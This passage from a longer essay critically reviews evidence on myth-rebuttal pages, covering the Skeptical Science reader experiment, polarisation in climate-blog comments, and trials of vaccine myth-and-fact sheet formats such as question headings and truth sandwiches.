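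Suppose, to take an invented case, that 100 readers all have a settled view worth 2 on the accuracy scale. Each time someone asks them, 25 answer 1, 50 answer 2 and 25 answer 3, purely by chance. They answer once, look at a blank page, and answer again:

| First answer | Readers | Average second answer | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | 50 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 2 | −1 |
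| All readers | 100 | 2 | 0 |

The least accurate readers seem to have gained a full point from a blank page, while the most accurate have lost one and the average has not changed.

The real results resemble this at both ends. BaerbelW counts the improvement among dismissive readers as good news, but also reports that some people who had strongly agreed with the facts became slightly less accurate, which was "not what we had hoped to see". Regression to the mean would produce both changes, so it may be a mistake to celebrate the first or worry much about the second. It can't easily explain why average agreement with myths fell across all readers, because it doesn't change the overall average, as the bottom row shows.

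The correlation between people's first scores and how much those scores changed was also weak. The researchers call it a "strong negative correlation", but they report a figure of −0.1, on a scale where −1 is a perfect negative relationship and 0 is none. It is statistically significant only because the sample was large.

Among people who began on the inaccurate side, 7.2% had moved to the accurate side by the second question, or about 150 people by my calculation from the published percentages.

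The paper doesn't report how many people moved from the accurate side to the inaccurate side. About 4,160 participants began on the accurate side, so if 3.6% of them had moved, they would have offset the 150 who moved the other way. Some of the 150 may also have just wavered from "slightly" wrong to "slightly" right, which is one step on the scale.

A control group would settle most of this. If dismissive visitors improved by 0.3 points after reading an unrelated page and by 0.5 after reading an entry, the entry would account for the other 0.2. Even without a control group, somebody could run a useful check on the team's anonymised data, which is online. Regression to the mean doesn't change how spread out the answers are. In the invented case, the second set of answers is still 25, 50 and 25. If the entries had really drawn the two extremes closer together, the second answers would be more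 tightly bunched than the first.

### Why some entries did better than others

Twenty entries had at least 50 participants each, and their results varied. The researchers closely compared the three best with the three worst and thought the difference was the replacement fact, a true explanation that accounts for as much as the myth did.

The idea is sensible because someone who believes the world is cooling has usually seen something that seems to show it, such as a graph of a decade in which temperatures barely rose. A headline that only says "it's warming" doesn't explain the graph. The second-worst entry, on the myth "it's cooling", had that headline, followed by complicated material on ocean cycles and statistics. In the best entry, on "climate impacts are not bad", the replacement fact was that the harms of warming far outweigh the benefits. The writers stated this simply and repeated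 it for farming, health, polar ice and other areas. A reader who had heard that warming helps some crops could keep that belief and still see why warming is harmful overall.

The basic and intermediate versions of "CO2 was higher in the past" were the worst and third-worst entries. The myth starts from a real puzzle about the ice sheets that existed about 445 million years ago, when the air may have held more than ten times as much carbon dioxide as it does now. Sceptics conclude that carbon dioxide can't warm the planet much. The replacement fact is that the sun was about 4% dimmer, so the earth needed far more carbon dioxide to stay free of ice. In the intermediate version, Cook says ice sheets could form then if carbon dioxide was below about 3,000 parts per million, compared with 500 today.

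Cook and colleagues write that neither version explains this fact, or the fallacy of assuming a single cause. Yet Cook himself wrote the archived intermediate version on Skeptical Science, and in the box at the top he states that "solar levels were also lower" when carbon dioxide was higher. He then explains that carbon dioxide is not the only driver of climate, which answers the fallacy without naming it. This version dates from 2015, so participants probably saw it for at least part of the experiment.

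The basic version fits the researchers' account better. In the archived text on Skeptical Science, the box at the top attributes the ice to "a coincidence of conditions", and the dimmer sun is mentioned only after passages on a geochemical model, marine life and mountain building. The 2023 revision didn't fix this. In the "At a glance" introduction, the sun first appears in the seventh of eight paragraphs, after rock weathering and supercontinents. A visitor who spends a minute on the page will probably not get that far.

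Setting out all six entries, as the researchers describe them, shows how thin the pattern is:

| Entry | Result | Replacement fact | Explicit fallacy explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Climate impacts are not bad" | Best | Clear and repeated | No |
| "Climate change is caused by albedo changes" | Second | Present, but not prominent | No |
| "Greenhouse effect is saturated" | Third | Only hinted at | No |
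| "CO2 was higher in the past", intermediate | Third-worst | Missing, they write | No |
| "It's cooling" | Second-worst | Little more than a denial | Yes |
| "CO2 was higher in the past", basic | Worst | Missing, they write | No |

The researchers write that the top three clearly explained replacement facts, but by their own description the third did not. The only entry with an explicit fallacy explanation was one of the worst. Six entries, two of them on the same myth, would be too few to establish a rule even if the pattern were consistent. Some of the twenty entries may have had only about 25 people rating each statement, so chance will have affected which ones came top and bottom.

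A referee complained that the reasons for the weak results came from the researchers, not the survey, which had no question about why people answered as they did. Cook and colleagues kept the comparison in their results and described it as a straightforward record of what each entry contained. In their conference abstract, *Results of the Skeptical Science experiment and impacts on relaunched website*, Winkler and Cook (2026) concede that they can only make "educated guesses".

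Another possible explanation is that people rated different statements for each entry, and some of those statements were odd measures of accuracy. For the best entry, the "fact" was that the effects of climate change are likely to be catastrophic. That is partly a forecast and partly a judgement about what counts as a catastrophe, and a careful climate scientist might only slightly agree. For "it's cooling", the fact began "I am certain", so a reader who became a little less certain but still believed in warming would count as less accurate. For "CO2 was higher in the past", the fact was that greenhouse gases affect the earth's temperature. Someone who had just read at length about the sun, volcanoes and continents might understand the entry and still agree with that a little less strongly.

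The team began rewriting entries about a year into the experiment, so the results for some entries combine responses from people who read the old text and people who read the new one. Comparing the two groups could have shown whether "At a glance" helped, but the paper reports no such comparison.

### What the redesign changes

The volunteers are rebuilding the whole site, which has kept much of its 2007 design and works badly on phones. BaerbelW explains that each entry in the new version will show the fact, the myth and any fallacies the myth relies on, up to five. Every fallacy will have its own page with a definition, examples and a list of the myths that rely on it. The relaunch still had no date in May 2026.

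BaerbelW thinks the experiment indicates that adding fallacy explanations is "a pretty good idea", but the result for the one explicit fallacy explanation gives little reason to think so. Evidence for these explanations has to come from laboratory experiments, in which researchers can give people the same correction with and without one. The experiment does give at least some support to replacement facts, and moving the fact about the dimmer sun to the top of every version of the carbon dioxide entry would take much less work than building a new website.

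Fallacy labels might also change how sceptics see the site. A list of myths under the heading "cherry picking" helps someone prepare an answer, but a sceptic may find it as dismissive as PauseAI's page. The team plans to repeat the experiment after the relaunch with some open-ended questions, which could show whether sceptics react this way.

### Like-minded talk in the comments

Sites like this may also entrench people on both sides by giving them a place to talk with others who agree. In *Chanting to the choir*, Metcalfe (2020) looked for signs of this in the comments at Skeptical Science and at JoNova, an Australian blog whose author rejects mainstream climate science. She chose three episodes of extreme weather that both sites had covered: Typhoon Haiyan in 2013, and a heatwave in Australia and floods in Britain in early 2014. At Skeptical Science, 55 people left 224 comments under the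 three posts, and at JoNova, 179 people left 653.

Metcalfe coded every comment for who wrote it, what seemed to motivate them and how they took part, for instance by adding information, going off topic or expressing a feeling. She also coded whether the wording left room for other views, as "perhaps" and "Dr X claims" do, or dismissed them, as "of course there is no evidence" does. A second researcher coded about a sixth of the comments separately and agreed with her 80% of the time on motives and 90% on the other questions.

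On both sites, about a quarter of the commenters wrote roughly 60% of the comments. Most were talking to people who already agreed with them, and they seldom tried to change anyone's mind. Commenters at Skeptical Science often wrote to inform, but in language so technical that Metcalfe doubted an ordinary reader could follow it. Those at JoNova made more jokes and insults.

Dissenters met heavy opposition on both Skeptical Science and JoNova. When a sceptic called Russ R. left 25 comments under the Skeptical Science post on the floods, 20 people wrote 72 replies disputing them, and four regulars wrote most of the replies. At JoNova, 18 people attacked a commenter who offered a different view in the typhoon thread, and Nova herself accused the commenter of "cult-like" blindness to the facts.

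There were exceptions. A sceptic called Bruiser argued at Skeptical Science that strong sunshine explained most of the Australian heat. Tom Curtis, a regular there, tried to refute this with a calculation, then conceded that its margins of error were so wide that Bruiser was right not to be convinced. Curtis kept his overall view but dropped a bad argument because someone had pushed back on it, an opportunity people don't get when they send a prewritten entry.

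A drawback of Metcalfe's coding is that "Professor Y shows that" counts as closing the subject, so a commenter who gives a correct answer with a good reference scores the same as one who blusters. She did not judge whether comments were accurate, and some readers accused her of treating Skeptical Science and JoNova as equals. She answered that Skeptical Science takes great care over its science and JoNova does the opposite, but that neither site was getting ordinary people to deliberate.

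The larger limitation is that these comments were on news posts, not on the rebuttal entries. A few dozen regulars who argued about floods in 2014 poorly represent the hundreds of thousands of people who arrive from Google, look at an entry and leave.

### Sorting and hardening

Two processes could fill a site with like-minded people. In sorting, people who already agree choose the same site. In hardening, the site makes its readers more extreme or more hostile. Finding that a site's readers are like-minded doesn't show that the site hardened them, because sorting alone could explain it.

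The evidence for sorting is good. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam, the communication researcher Christel van Eck said that readers of both kinds of climate blog mainly visit those that confirm their views, but said only that blogs "may" reinforce those views. Her survey recruited people through the blogs themselves. RealClimate (2019), a blog run by climate scientists, invited its readers to take part with a chance of winning a $20 gift card. Keen readers are more likely than one-time visitors to answer such an invitation, so the survey may overstate how committed the audiences are.

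*Climate change risk perceptions of audiences in the climate change blogosphere* (van Eck, Mulder and van der Linden) accounted for 84% of the variation in how risky the same audiences thought climate change was. Emotion mattered far more than knowledge. This may be bad news for people who write factual entries, but the link with emotion is unsurprising, because feeling alarmed by something and thinking it dangerous are nearly the same thing.

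Moderation partly determines who takes part. A blogger who writes as "...and Then There's Physics" said in a comment below Metcalfe's post that he had wanted civil discussion between the sides. Without strict moderation, his threads turned into fights, but when he moderated strictly, most of the people who doubted human-caused warming stayed away. Skeptical Science's rules against politics and personal attacks probably have a similar effect, intended or not.

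Hardening is more difficult to show. Brüggemann, Elgesem and colleagues (2020), in *Mutual Group Polarization in the Blogosphere*, collected 48,140 blog posts about climate change from one year. About 15% contained at least two words such as "hoax", "denier" or "alarmist". The researchers analysed 565 accusations of dishonesty in 326 posts. Both sides made these accusations, usually against the other side in general and seldom about a particular lie. The researchers infer that bloggers were writing for their own supporters, and that reading such posts is "very likely" to polarise people further.

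That may be true, but Brüggemann and colleagues studied posts, not readers. They also selected posts that contained accusations, so their sample can't show how bloggers usually write. They conclude that bloggers don't give reasons for their accusations, but they found arguments of some kind in about 60% of them.

Some sceptics say that hostile treatment pushed them away. Barry Woods, who has written for sceptical blogs, commented below Metcalfe's post that he knew nothing about climate change when a scientist friend sent him to RealClimate in 2009. The moderators blocked him after about three comments, and he says the site alienated him within hours. He also quoted a study of comments on a sceptical blog, where several people recalled being put off by RealClimate's dismissive tone or its failure to answer questions. These accounts deserve some weight because they describe the harm that rebuttal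 sites might do. But people who had the same experience and accepted the science anyway would not be telling their stories on a sceptical blog, and converts to any view tend to remember their old opponents as rude.

The experiment at Skeptical Science is the most direct evidence on hardening because it measured the same people's views before and after they read. On average, convinced readers became less convinced and dismissive readers became less dismissive, the opposite of what hardening would produce. Regression to the mean could have hidden some hardening, and nearly half the participants already had the top score, so theirs couldn't rise. The researchers also didn't ask participants how they felt about the other side, and they studied only one visit per person. Still, these results show no sign that a single visit drives people apart.

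### Teaching the choir to sing

Cook and colleagues answer the charge that the site preaches to the converted by suggesting that it may be "teaching the choir to sing", a phrase they borrow from other researchers. Many people who accept climate science avoid the subject with friends and family because they fear an argument. Their silence makes concern about climate change look rarer than it is, which keeps others silent too. An entry that prepares someone for the usual objections might give them the confidence to speak, and those conversations can raise awareness among people who would never visit the site.

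This is a reasonable defence, and it changes what counts as success. If the entries are for supporters, it doesn't matter that most visitors already agree, just as it doesn't matter that most people who buy a phrasebook already want to visit the country.

It is still only a hypothesis that visitors come to Skeptical Science for material to use against misinformation. An early draft of the paper stated this more firmly. Both referees objected that the draft described 45% as "most". One added that the survey had not asked visitors why they came, and that they might have been curious or doing their own research. Cook and colleagues conceded both points and softened the text.

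The results only partly fit the defence. A supporter who spends a minute on an entry can paste its link into an argument, but probably hasn't learned the answer well enough to explain it in conversation. Reading the entries would also be poor preparation for arguing if convinced readers really did come away slightly less sure of the facts. Bilola suggested measuring whether reading makes people more willing to discuss climate change. A fuller test would also follow up on those conversations and ask the other person, who may never have heard of Skeptical Science, whether the discussion was useful.

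## Vaccine myth-and-fact sheets and the experiments on their format

Health organisations often answer doubts about vaccines with a sheet that prints each myth beside a fact. AWHONN, an American nurses' association, offers one about flu in eleven languages in its *Flu Vaccine Resources* (2025). These sheets resemble one-page rebuttal lists, in which each entry has a claim, a label and a short answer. They are also easy to test, because researchers can give some people the sheet, others the same facts in a different layout, and a control group something unrelated. The Skeptical Science test lacked such a control group.

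For years, the best-known result of these experiments was that the sheets could spread the myths they list. Later experiments mostly found no sign of this. They also found that the layout of a correction matters much less than whether people read one.

### Why denying a myth might spread it

People are more likely to believe a statement if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Schwarz (2007) explains that familiarity is usually a reasonable guide, because an opinion we hear often is usually one that many people hold. But a statement can feel familiar for irrelevant reasons. In one experiment, people were more likely to accept "Osorno is a city in Chile" when the researchers printed it in an easy-to-read dark blue than in a harder-to-read pale blue.

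A correction normally has to mention the myth, which makes the myth more familiar. At first this does no harm, because readers also remember that the myth was false. But memory for such details fades faster than a vague sense of familiarity. Someone who reads on Monday that "the side effects are worse than the flu" is a myth may remember by Friday only that they saw the claim somewhere.

Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz tested this with a flyer called "Facts & Myths" from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some people read the flyer, some read a version with only the facts, and some read nothing. Right after reading the full flyer, people mistook 4% of the myths for facts and 3% of the facts for myths. Another group, tested half an hour after reading it, mistook 15% of the myths for facts but only 2% of the facts for myths. According to Schwarz, this group also viewed flu vaccination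 less favourably and had less intention of getting vaccinated than people who had read no flyer. The version with only the facts still had a good effect after half an hour. Schwarz concluded that it is usually safer not to repeat myths at all.

This advice was influential, but the evidence for it was thin. Skurnik and his colleagues never published the study, so other researchers know it mainly from Schwarz's summary. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) nevertheless calls it the only clear demonstration that familiarity can make a correction backfire.

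The rise from 4% to 15% doesn't demonstrate backfire, because Schwarz gives no figure for people who never saw the flyer. Nyhan and Reifler (2015), in *Does correcting myths about the flu vaccine work?*, found that 43% of Americans believed the flu vaccine can give you flu. That figure covers only one myth and comes from a different sample. But if the flyer's readers would otherwise have accepted even a quarter of the myths, 15% would mean the flyer had worked and its effect had started to wear off.

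The drop in intentions below those of people who read nothing is better evidence of harm. But the study's registration record, the University of Michigan's *Memory for Flu Facts and Myths and Effects on Vaccine Intentions*, describes a drop only relative to people who had just read the flyer and people who had read the facts alone. Reading had raised intentions in both groups, so a lower score than theirs could also mean that a benefit had faded.

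People also garbled the study as they retold it. In 2007 the Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine, reported that older people who read the flyer misremembered 28% of its false statements as true within half an hour, and 40% three days later. But the registration record limits the study to people aged 18 to 26. The figures seem to come from another experiment that Schwarz describes, in which younger and older adults read claims such as "Shark cartilage is good for your arthritis", each marked true or false. After three days, older adults mistook false claims for true ones 29% of the time if they had seen them once, and 40% if they had seen them three times. This suggests that repeated warnings can confuse older people, at least when the warning is the word "false" with no explanation.

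### The strongest published case for backfire

Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala published some of the best evidence for the warning in *Misinformation lingers in memory* (2017). They divided 120 students from universities in Edinburgh and Naples into four groups. One group read a booklet that set ten vaccine myths beside ten facts, taken almost word for word from the World Health Organization. Another saw charts comparing the risks of measles, mumps and rubella with those of the combined MMR vaccine. A third saw photographs of unvaccinated children with these diseases. The control group read advice on avoiding medical errors. Everyone answered three questions immediately afterwards and again a week later.

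Right after reading the booklet, students believed slightly less strongly than the control group that vaccines cause autism, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, judging from the published differences. A week later, their belief was 0.8 points stronger than the control group's, and they were less willing to vaccinate a future child. Students who had seen the photographs a week earlier rated serious side effects as more likely than the control group did, by 2.2 points on a six-point scale. Pluviano and colleagues later found a similar pattern for the booklet among 60 parents.

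These effects are large, and statistical tests showed they were unlikely to be due to chance. But each group had only about 30 people, and the researchers measured each outcome with a single question. In a group of 30, eight people answering three points higher would produce a gap of 0.8 points, even if nobody else changed their answer.

Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the experiment with 380 British adults. They used the same materials but asked seven questions about each outcome, and a few questions before participants read anything. They also added a fifth group that read only the myths, each labelled as a myth, with no facts. If familiarity can make a correction backfire, it should do so in this group, because these readers have little to remember except the myth.

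Ecker and colleagues found no backfire in any group, including parents and the third of participants with the most negative views of vaccines, both of whom they analysed separately. They also found none when they analysed only the three questions that Pluviano and colleagues had used. Immediately after reading the myths with the facts, people were less worried about side effects than the control group and less likely to believe that vaccines cause autism. A week later these differences had shrunk, and they were no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they had made. Reading only the myths had no clear effect.

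The control group's results show how easily a researcher could find backfire by mistake. Immediately after reading about medical errors, and nothing about vaccines, 20% of the control group were more worried about vaccines than at the start, compared with 5% of people who had read the myths and facts. If Ecker and colleagues had tested only the group that read bare myths, they would have seen 20% of it become more worried and might have blamed the myths. Average worry in the control group also fell over the week, so without this group they might have credited a useless leaflet with reducing worry.

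Ecker and colleagues may have missed small effects, and they ran their study in an unusual setting for questions about vaccines, Britain in mid-2021, during a mass vaccination campaign. But other experiments support the same conclusion. In one that Ecker and colleagues describe, Swire and colleagues (2017) corrected common myths in conditions that ought to favour backfire, with brief corrections, older participants and a delay of up to three weeks. Belief in the myths still fell in every condition.

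One possible exception is a reader who has never heard the myth, because the correction itself makes it familiar. Ecker and colleagues call the evidence for this "mixed at best". The risk might still be a reason to leave the rarest claims out of a handout for the general public. A large rebuttal list carries less of this risk, because readers usually reach an entry by looking for that claim or following a link to it.

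### Myth first, fact first or no myth at all

Even if repeating a myth does no harm, some layouts might correct it better than others, and there are plausible arguments for several. A myth-first correction reminds readers what they believe just before contradicting it, so they notice the conflict, and it ends with the fact, which is then freshest in their memory. A fact-first correction starts from the truth, so readers see the myth as a departure from it. A fact-only correction doesn't mention the myth.

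Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, compared these layouts in four experiments. In the first, 588 Americans read a misleading article about climate change and then a correction of about 560 words in one of the three formats. Average scores on general questions about the climate were similar across the formats, between 3.50 and 3.64 out of 5. These results were about ten times more probable if the formats were equally good than if they differed, which is evidence of no difference rather than just a failure to find one. The formats did differ on one question, which asked how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The correct answer in the text was 97%. People who read the myth first put it at 77% on average, while the other two groups put it at 88% or 89%. This was only one question,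 but a short, surprising number may be worth putting first.

The next experiment involved 1,002 students in a free online course on climate science denial. Each student watched half the lectures with the myth first and half with the fact first. Average knowledge rose from 4.31 to 4.56 out of 5, and the order made no difference. The students already knew most of the answers, so there was little room for one order to do better. The experiment also had no control group.

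The researchers then tried much shorter corrections, of about 65 words, on myths about alcohol, animals, the brain, hypnotism and flu. They took the flu items directly from the material Schwarz describes. Some sets contained both myths and facts, some reworded every myth as a true statement, and some contained only corrected myths. Among 99 people tested immediately, every layout reduced belief in the myths and none clearly beat the others, though the sample was too small to rule out modest differences. Among 197 students tested after one or three weeks, every layout still reduced belief, but myth-first corrections did slightly better than fact-first ones, contrary to much of the advice to writers.

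The layout of a correction made far less difference than correcting the myth at all. The usual measure is partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor explains after accounting for the other factors. In the last experiment, the largest difference between layouts explained about 2% of the variation, compared with 28% when the analysis included the group that had read no correction.

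In that experiment, students who had read only corrected myths on a subject later doubted true statements about it more than students who had read nothing. Perhaps they had learned that the questionnaire's claims about a subject such as alcohol tended to be false. Swire-Thompson and colleagues think this may be an artefact of the test. But a rebuttal list also consists of one false claim after another, so someone who reads a lot of it could come to doubt true claims too. The writer can easily avoid this by including some true claims and confirming them.

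### Questions as headings

FAQs instead ask a question in the heading and answer it in the text. "Does the new COVID-19 vaccine alter your DNA? No" brings the myth to mind without asserting it. A question may also make readers try to answer it before they read on, which might help them remember the answer.

Challenger, Sumner and Bott (2022), in *COVID-19 myth-busting*, compared three formats for correcting eleven myths circulating in Britain in early 2021, such as the claim that lockdowns don't work. Each participant saw poster-like images in one format: question and answer, fact-only, or a fact followed by the myth. Of 2,215 people who did the first session, 1,291 gave usable answers again between 6 and 20 days later. All three formats reduced agreement with the myths, and some of the reduction lasted. The study had no control group, so the size of the reduction is uncertain, but the comparison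 between formats is still fair.

The format made a difference only for people who already believed a myth fairly strongly. Immediately after reading, questions and fact-first corrections worked better for them than facts alone, and the researchers found the same in a separate sample of 2,084 people. At the later test, questions did slightly better than fact-first corrections (p = 0.031) but no better than facts alone (p = 0.70). Challenger and colleagues recommend questions, which seems reasonable, but the gain was small. The advantage of questions over facts alone grew by about 0.04 points for each extra point of initial belief, or about 0.2 points between the least and most convinced people on the six-point scale.

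A trial with Australian parents isolated the effect of the heading more cleanly. In *Addressing Myths and Vaccine Hesitancy*, Steffens, Dunn and colleagues (2021) gave three groups the same corrective text under different headings. One group saw "Myth: Vaccines overwhelm a baby's immune system", another saw "Can vaccines overwhelm a baby's immune system?", and the third saw a statement that a baby's immune system can cope. A control group read an unrelated text. Of the 788 parents of young children who began the trial, 454 finished.

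Only the question headings lowered agreement with the myths more than the control text did. The difference was 0.30 points (d = 0.39), about as large as the average advantage of refutation texts in classrooms (d and g are calculated in much the same way). It appeared only immediately after reading, and at least a week later no group differed measurably from the control. Repeating the myths did no detectable harm, but Steffens and colleagues still advise writers to repeat them sparingly and always with a correction.

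Turning a heading into a question is easy, and it may have a benefit that these trials didn't measure. The engineer who follows a link to PauseAI's page finds her view listed as a statement to be rebutted, "AI cannot have goals or autonomy". If the heading were "Can AI have goals of its own?", she could start reading without first being told she is wrong, and the answer could be something other than yes or no. The vaccine questions all had settled answers, though, so the trials can't show how well the format works on questions where experts disagree.

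Questions are risky because people skim. Challenger and colleagues point out that someone who reads only "Does the COVID-19 vaccine change your DNA?" may come away with a new suspicion. The answer should come directly under the question, and a list of questions without answers is probably a bad idea.

### Truth sandwiches

Some experts recommend a "truth sandwich", which states a fact, then the myth, then a fact again. A University of Pennsylvania team compared this format with myth-first messages, fact-only messages and no message in a trial of about 890 American adults who were worried about the safety of COVID vaccines. Penn Medicine's *What are the best ways to debunk COVID vaccine misinformation?* (2025) shows the three versions of a message on infertility, which contain almost the same words in a different order.

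CIDRAP's news report *COVID vaccine myth-busting can work, study suggests* describes a trial in which a message giving a myth and then the facts strengthened intentions to get a booster among the 361 participants who had already had at least two doses. None of the messages had any measurable effect on the 531 who had had one dose or none, whom a campaign would most want to reach. Penn Medicine announced the results more favorably, saying that hesitant people were more likely to consider a shot after hearing this kind of message.

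Even the good result may be luck. Three messages and two groups make six comparisons with the control, and only one of them showed a benefit. If none of the messages did anything, and each comparison had the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 0.26

So a quarter of such trials would produce a "winner" by chance, unless the researchers used a stricter threshold. Steffens and colleagues did, reporting a 99.17% confidence interval instead of the usual 95%, as a correction for six comparisons would require.

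Swire-Thompson, Butler and Rapp (2025), in *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation*, tested the sandwich more directly, using myths about cancer. Across two experiments with 1,046 people, they compared it with a myth-first correction and with no correction. Both corrections were highly effective. The sandwich worked no better than the myth-first correction immediately or two weeks later, or among people who favoured alternative medicine, who are especially likely to believe such myths.

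The truth sandwich might have an advantage other than correcting beliefs. In *Beyond Belief Correction*, Wouters (2025) showed fact-checks of a health claim to 752 Dutch participants. Those who saw a truth sandwich were more inclined to think the fact-checkers wanted to inform rather than manipulate them, and were the least resistant to reading more fact-checks. Wouters suggests that the classic format may still be better for correcting the belief. A layout could therefore affect whether readers feel that someone is trying to manipulate them even if it makes no difference to belief, and most of the other trials didn't measure this.

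Here are all the format trials together:

| Trial | People | Latest test | Difference between layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swire-Thompson and colleagues, climate article | 588 | Same session | None on general beliefs; myth-first worse on one question |
| Swire-Thompson and colleagues, online course | 1,002 | End of course | None |
| Swire-Thompson and colleagues, mixed myths | 99 | Same session | None clear |
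| Swire-Thompson and colleagues, mixed myths | 197 | 1 or 3 weeks | Myth-first slightly better than fact-first |
| Challenger and colleagues, COVID-19 | 1,291 | 6 to 20 days | Questions slightly better than fact-first, for strong believers |
| Steffens and colleagues, parents | 454 | At least 1 week | Only questions beat the control, and only at first |
| Pennsylvania booster trial, in CIDRAP | 892 | After the message | Only myth-first beat the control, and only among the vaccinated |
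| Swire-Thompson and colleagues, truth sandwich | 1,046 | 2 weeks | None |

If one layout were much better than the rest, it would probably have done best in more than one experiment by now. Rebuttal writers can choose whichever layout is clearest for the claim and use the time saved to work on the explanation.

### Answering the claim or exposing the trick

Writers also have to decide what to put in the answer. A topic rebuttal gives the facts about the subject. A technique rebuttal is a fallacy explanation used in a debate, and it exposes the trick that makes the claim persuasive. *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* illustrates both with World Health Organization guidance on facing vaccine deniers in public. If a denier insists that vaccines should be 100% safe, a topic rebuttal would describe vaccines' good safety record. A technique rebuttal would point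 out that the demand is an impossible expectation, because no medical product is 100% safe.

Technique rebuttals are attractive because deniers of different scientific findings use the same few techniques. The usual list is fake experts, logical fallacies, impossible expectations, cherry-picked data and conspiracy theories. An advocate can learn to recognise these five techniques much more easily than she can learn the facts about every vaccine.

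Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch compared the two approaches in six experiments published in 2019, most of them about vaccination. In their standard set-up, participants read about dysomeria, a disease the researchers had invented so that nobody would already have an opinion about it, and learned that doctors recommended a vaccine. They then followed a public discussion in which a denier argued against vaccinating. An advocate for science replied with a topic rebuttal, a technique rebuttal or both, or nobody replied.

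The denier made people's attitudes to vaccination less favourable and weakened their intentions to get the vaccine, most of all when nobody replied. Topic and technique rebuttals each reduced the damage by about the same amount. Schmid and Betsch found no evidence that using both was better than using one. They also found no backfire, even in groups they had expected to be vulnerable, such as American conservatives.

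These experiments are much better evidence for fallacy explanations than the single entry in the Skeptical Science test. But answers that combined the facts with a fallacy explanation did no better than the facts alone, so the experiments give little support to the site's plan to add such explanations to its entries. A fallacy explanation may be most useful to someone who doesn't have the facts to hand.

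The experiments also studied onlookers, not opponents. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, which reused the invented disease in three experiments with a mock television debate, explains that the researchers did not recruit science deniers because deniers are less willing to change their minds. So the result supports answering a false claim for the sake of onlookers, but it doesn't show how the person who made the claim will react. A later study, *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, found that a hostile tone made little difference to how persuasive a rebuttal was, though the person being rebutted presumably minds the hostility more.

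Technique rebuttals need particular care when the underlying question is open. It is fair to call 100% safety an impossible expectation for vaccines, because no medicine is completely safe and we use medicines anyway. The same charge could be made against someone who demands proof that advanced AI can't cause a catastrophe, or a sceptic who demands proof that it will. Either demand may be too strong, but that depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much we would lose by being cautious, which are the questions in dispute.

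### Beliefs move more easily than intentions

People can stop believing a vaccine myth without becoming more willing to get the vaccine. Ecker and colleagues' myths and facts reduced false beliefs but barely changed people's willingness to vaccinate a child. Steffens and colleagues found no effect of any heading on parents' intentions. In Schmid and Betsch's (2022) *Benefits and Pitfalls of Debunking Interventions to Counter mRNA Vaccination Misinformation*, text-based corrections also reduced false beliefs in two experiments with 2,444 people.

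Corrections sometimes reduce false beliefs about vaccines while making some people less willing to vaccinate. Nyhan and Reifler gave Americans a correction adapted from the CDC's website, and it reduced both the belief that the flu vaccine causes flu and concern about the vaccine's safety. But among people who were very worried about side effects, it also reduced the intention to get vaccinated. Nyhan and three colleagues had found something similar in 2014, in *Effective messages in vaccine promotion*. Parents who read CDC text about MMR and autism became less likely to believe in a link, but the parents who were already least favourable to vaccines became less willing to vaccinate.

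Belief in the myth fell, so this is not strictly a backfire effect. But it may be worse for a health agency, which cares more about vaccination than about questionnaire scores. Perhaps a worried parent has several reasons for worrying, and an attack on one prompts her to think of the others. If autism was never her main concern, a page about it doesn't address what worries her. But Ecker and colleagues did not find this result in the most hesitant third of their sample, so it may not be general.

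Intentions are only what people say they will do, and none of the format trials checked whether anyone went on to get vaccinated. Pluviano and colleagues suggested that future researchers use vaccination records. A parent might fully intend to vaccinate but miss the appointment because she couldn't get the morning off, which a different heading on a fact sheet wouldn't prevent.

### When the publisher changes the page

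In an experiment, everyone in a group reads the same text, but people who follow a link read whatever the publisher has on the page when they click. For years, anyone arguing about autism and vaccines could link to the CDC's page on the subject, where the agency said that studies had found no connection between the two. The CDC was a natural choice because it was the national authority, and researchers such as Nyhan used its text as a standard correction.

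On 19 November 2025 the CDC rewrote that page to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" was "not an evidence-based claim" because studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk. The CDC explained in a footnote that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, told the New York Times that he had ordered the change himself.

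The new wording used the same technique as the World Health Organization's example. No set of studies can rule out every possible effect of every vaccine in every child, so no claim of safety can meet that standard. Before the page was rewritten, large studies had looked for a link with autism and not found one.

The change did affect people who had relied on the page. Its address stayed the same, so old links kept working, and nothing warned the people who had posted them. Suppose someone had answered a worried father in 2023 with only a link to the CDC page. If he clicked on it in December 2025, he found the government's health agency apparently agreeing with him. The sender was then worse off than if she had sent nothing, because she had vouched for the CDC as an authority by linking to it. Clinics and schools that had linked to the page had the same problem until someone checked the link.

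Schwarz had worried in 2007 about a milder version of this, in which people might remember a myth from a CDC flyer, forget that the CDC had denied it, and repeat it as something the CDC had told them. He cited an internet rumour about flesh-eating bananas, which people eventually attributed to the CDC although the agency had tried to debunk it. In November 2025, readers could accurately attribute doubts about vaccines and autism to the CDC.

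The danger is greatest for entries that ask readers to trust the publisher. A correction that works because readers defer to the publisher, as the bare "This statement is false" probably did in the neuromyth experiment, can suddenly stop working if the publisher changes sides or loses its reputation. A correction that sets out the evidence and names the studies gives readers something they can check elsewhere.

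People who post links can protect themselves by pasting the important sentences into the reply, with the date, and linking to a saved copy of the page. Publishers need to update old pages, since Skeptical Science revises its entries for good reasons and a page on AI from 2023 would now be badly out of date. But they can help by keeping a public record of changes, because a reader who follows an old link should be able to see what the page said when somebody recommended it.

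## Fixed pages against tailored replies and AI chatbots

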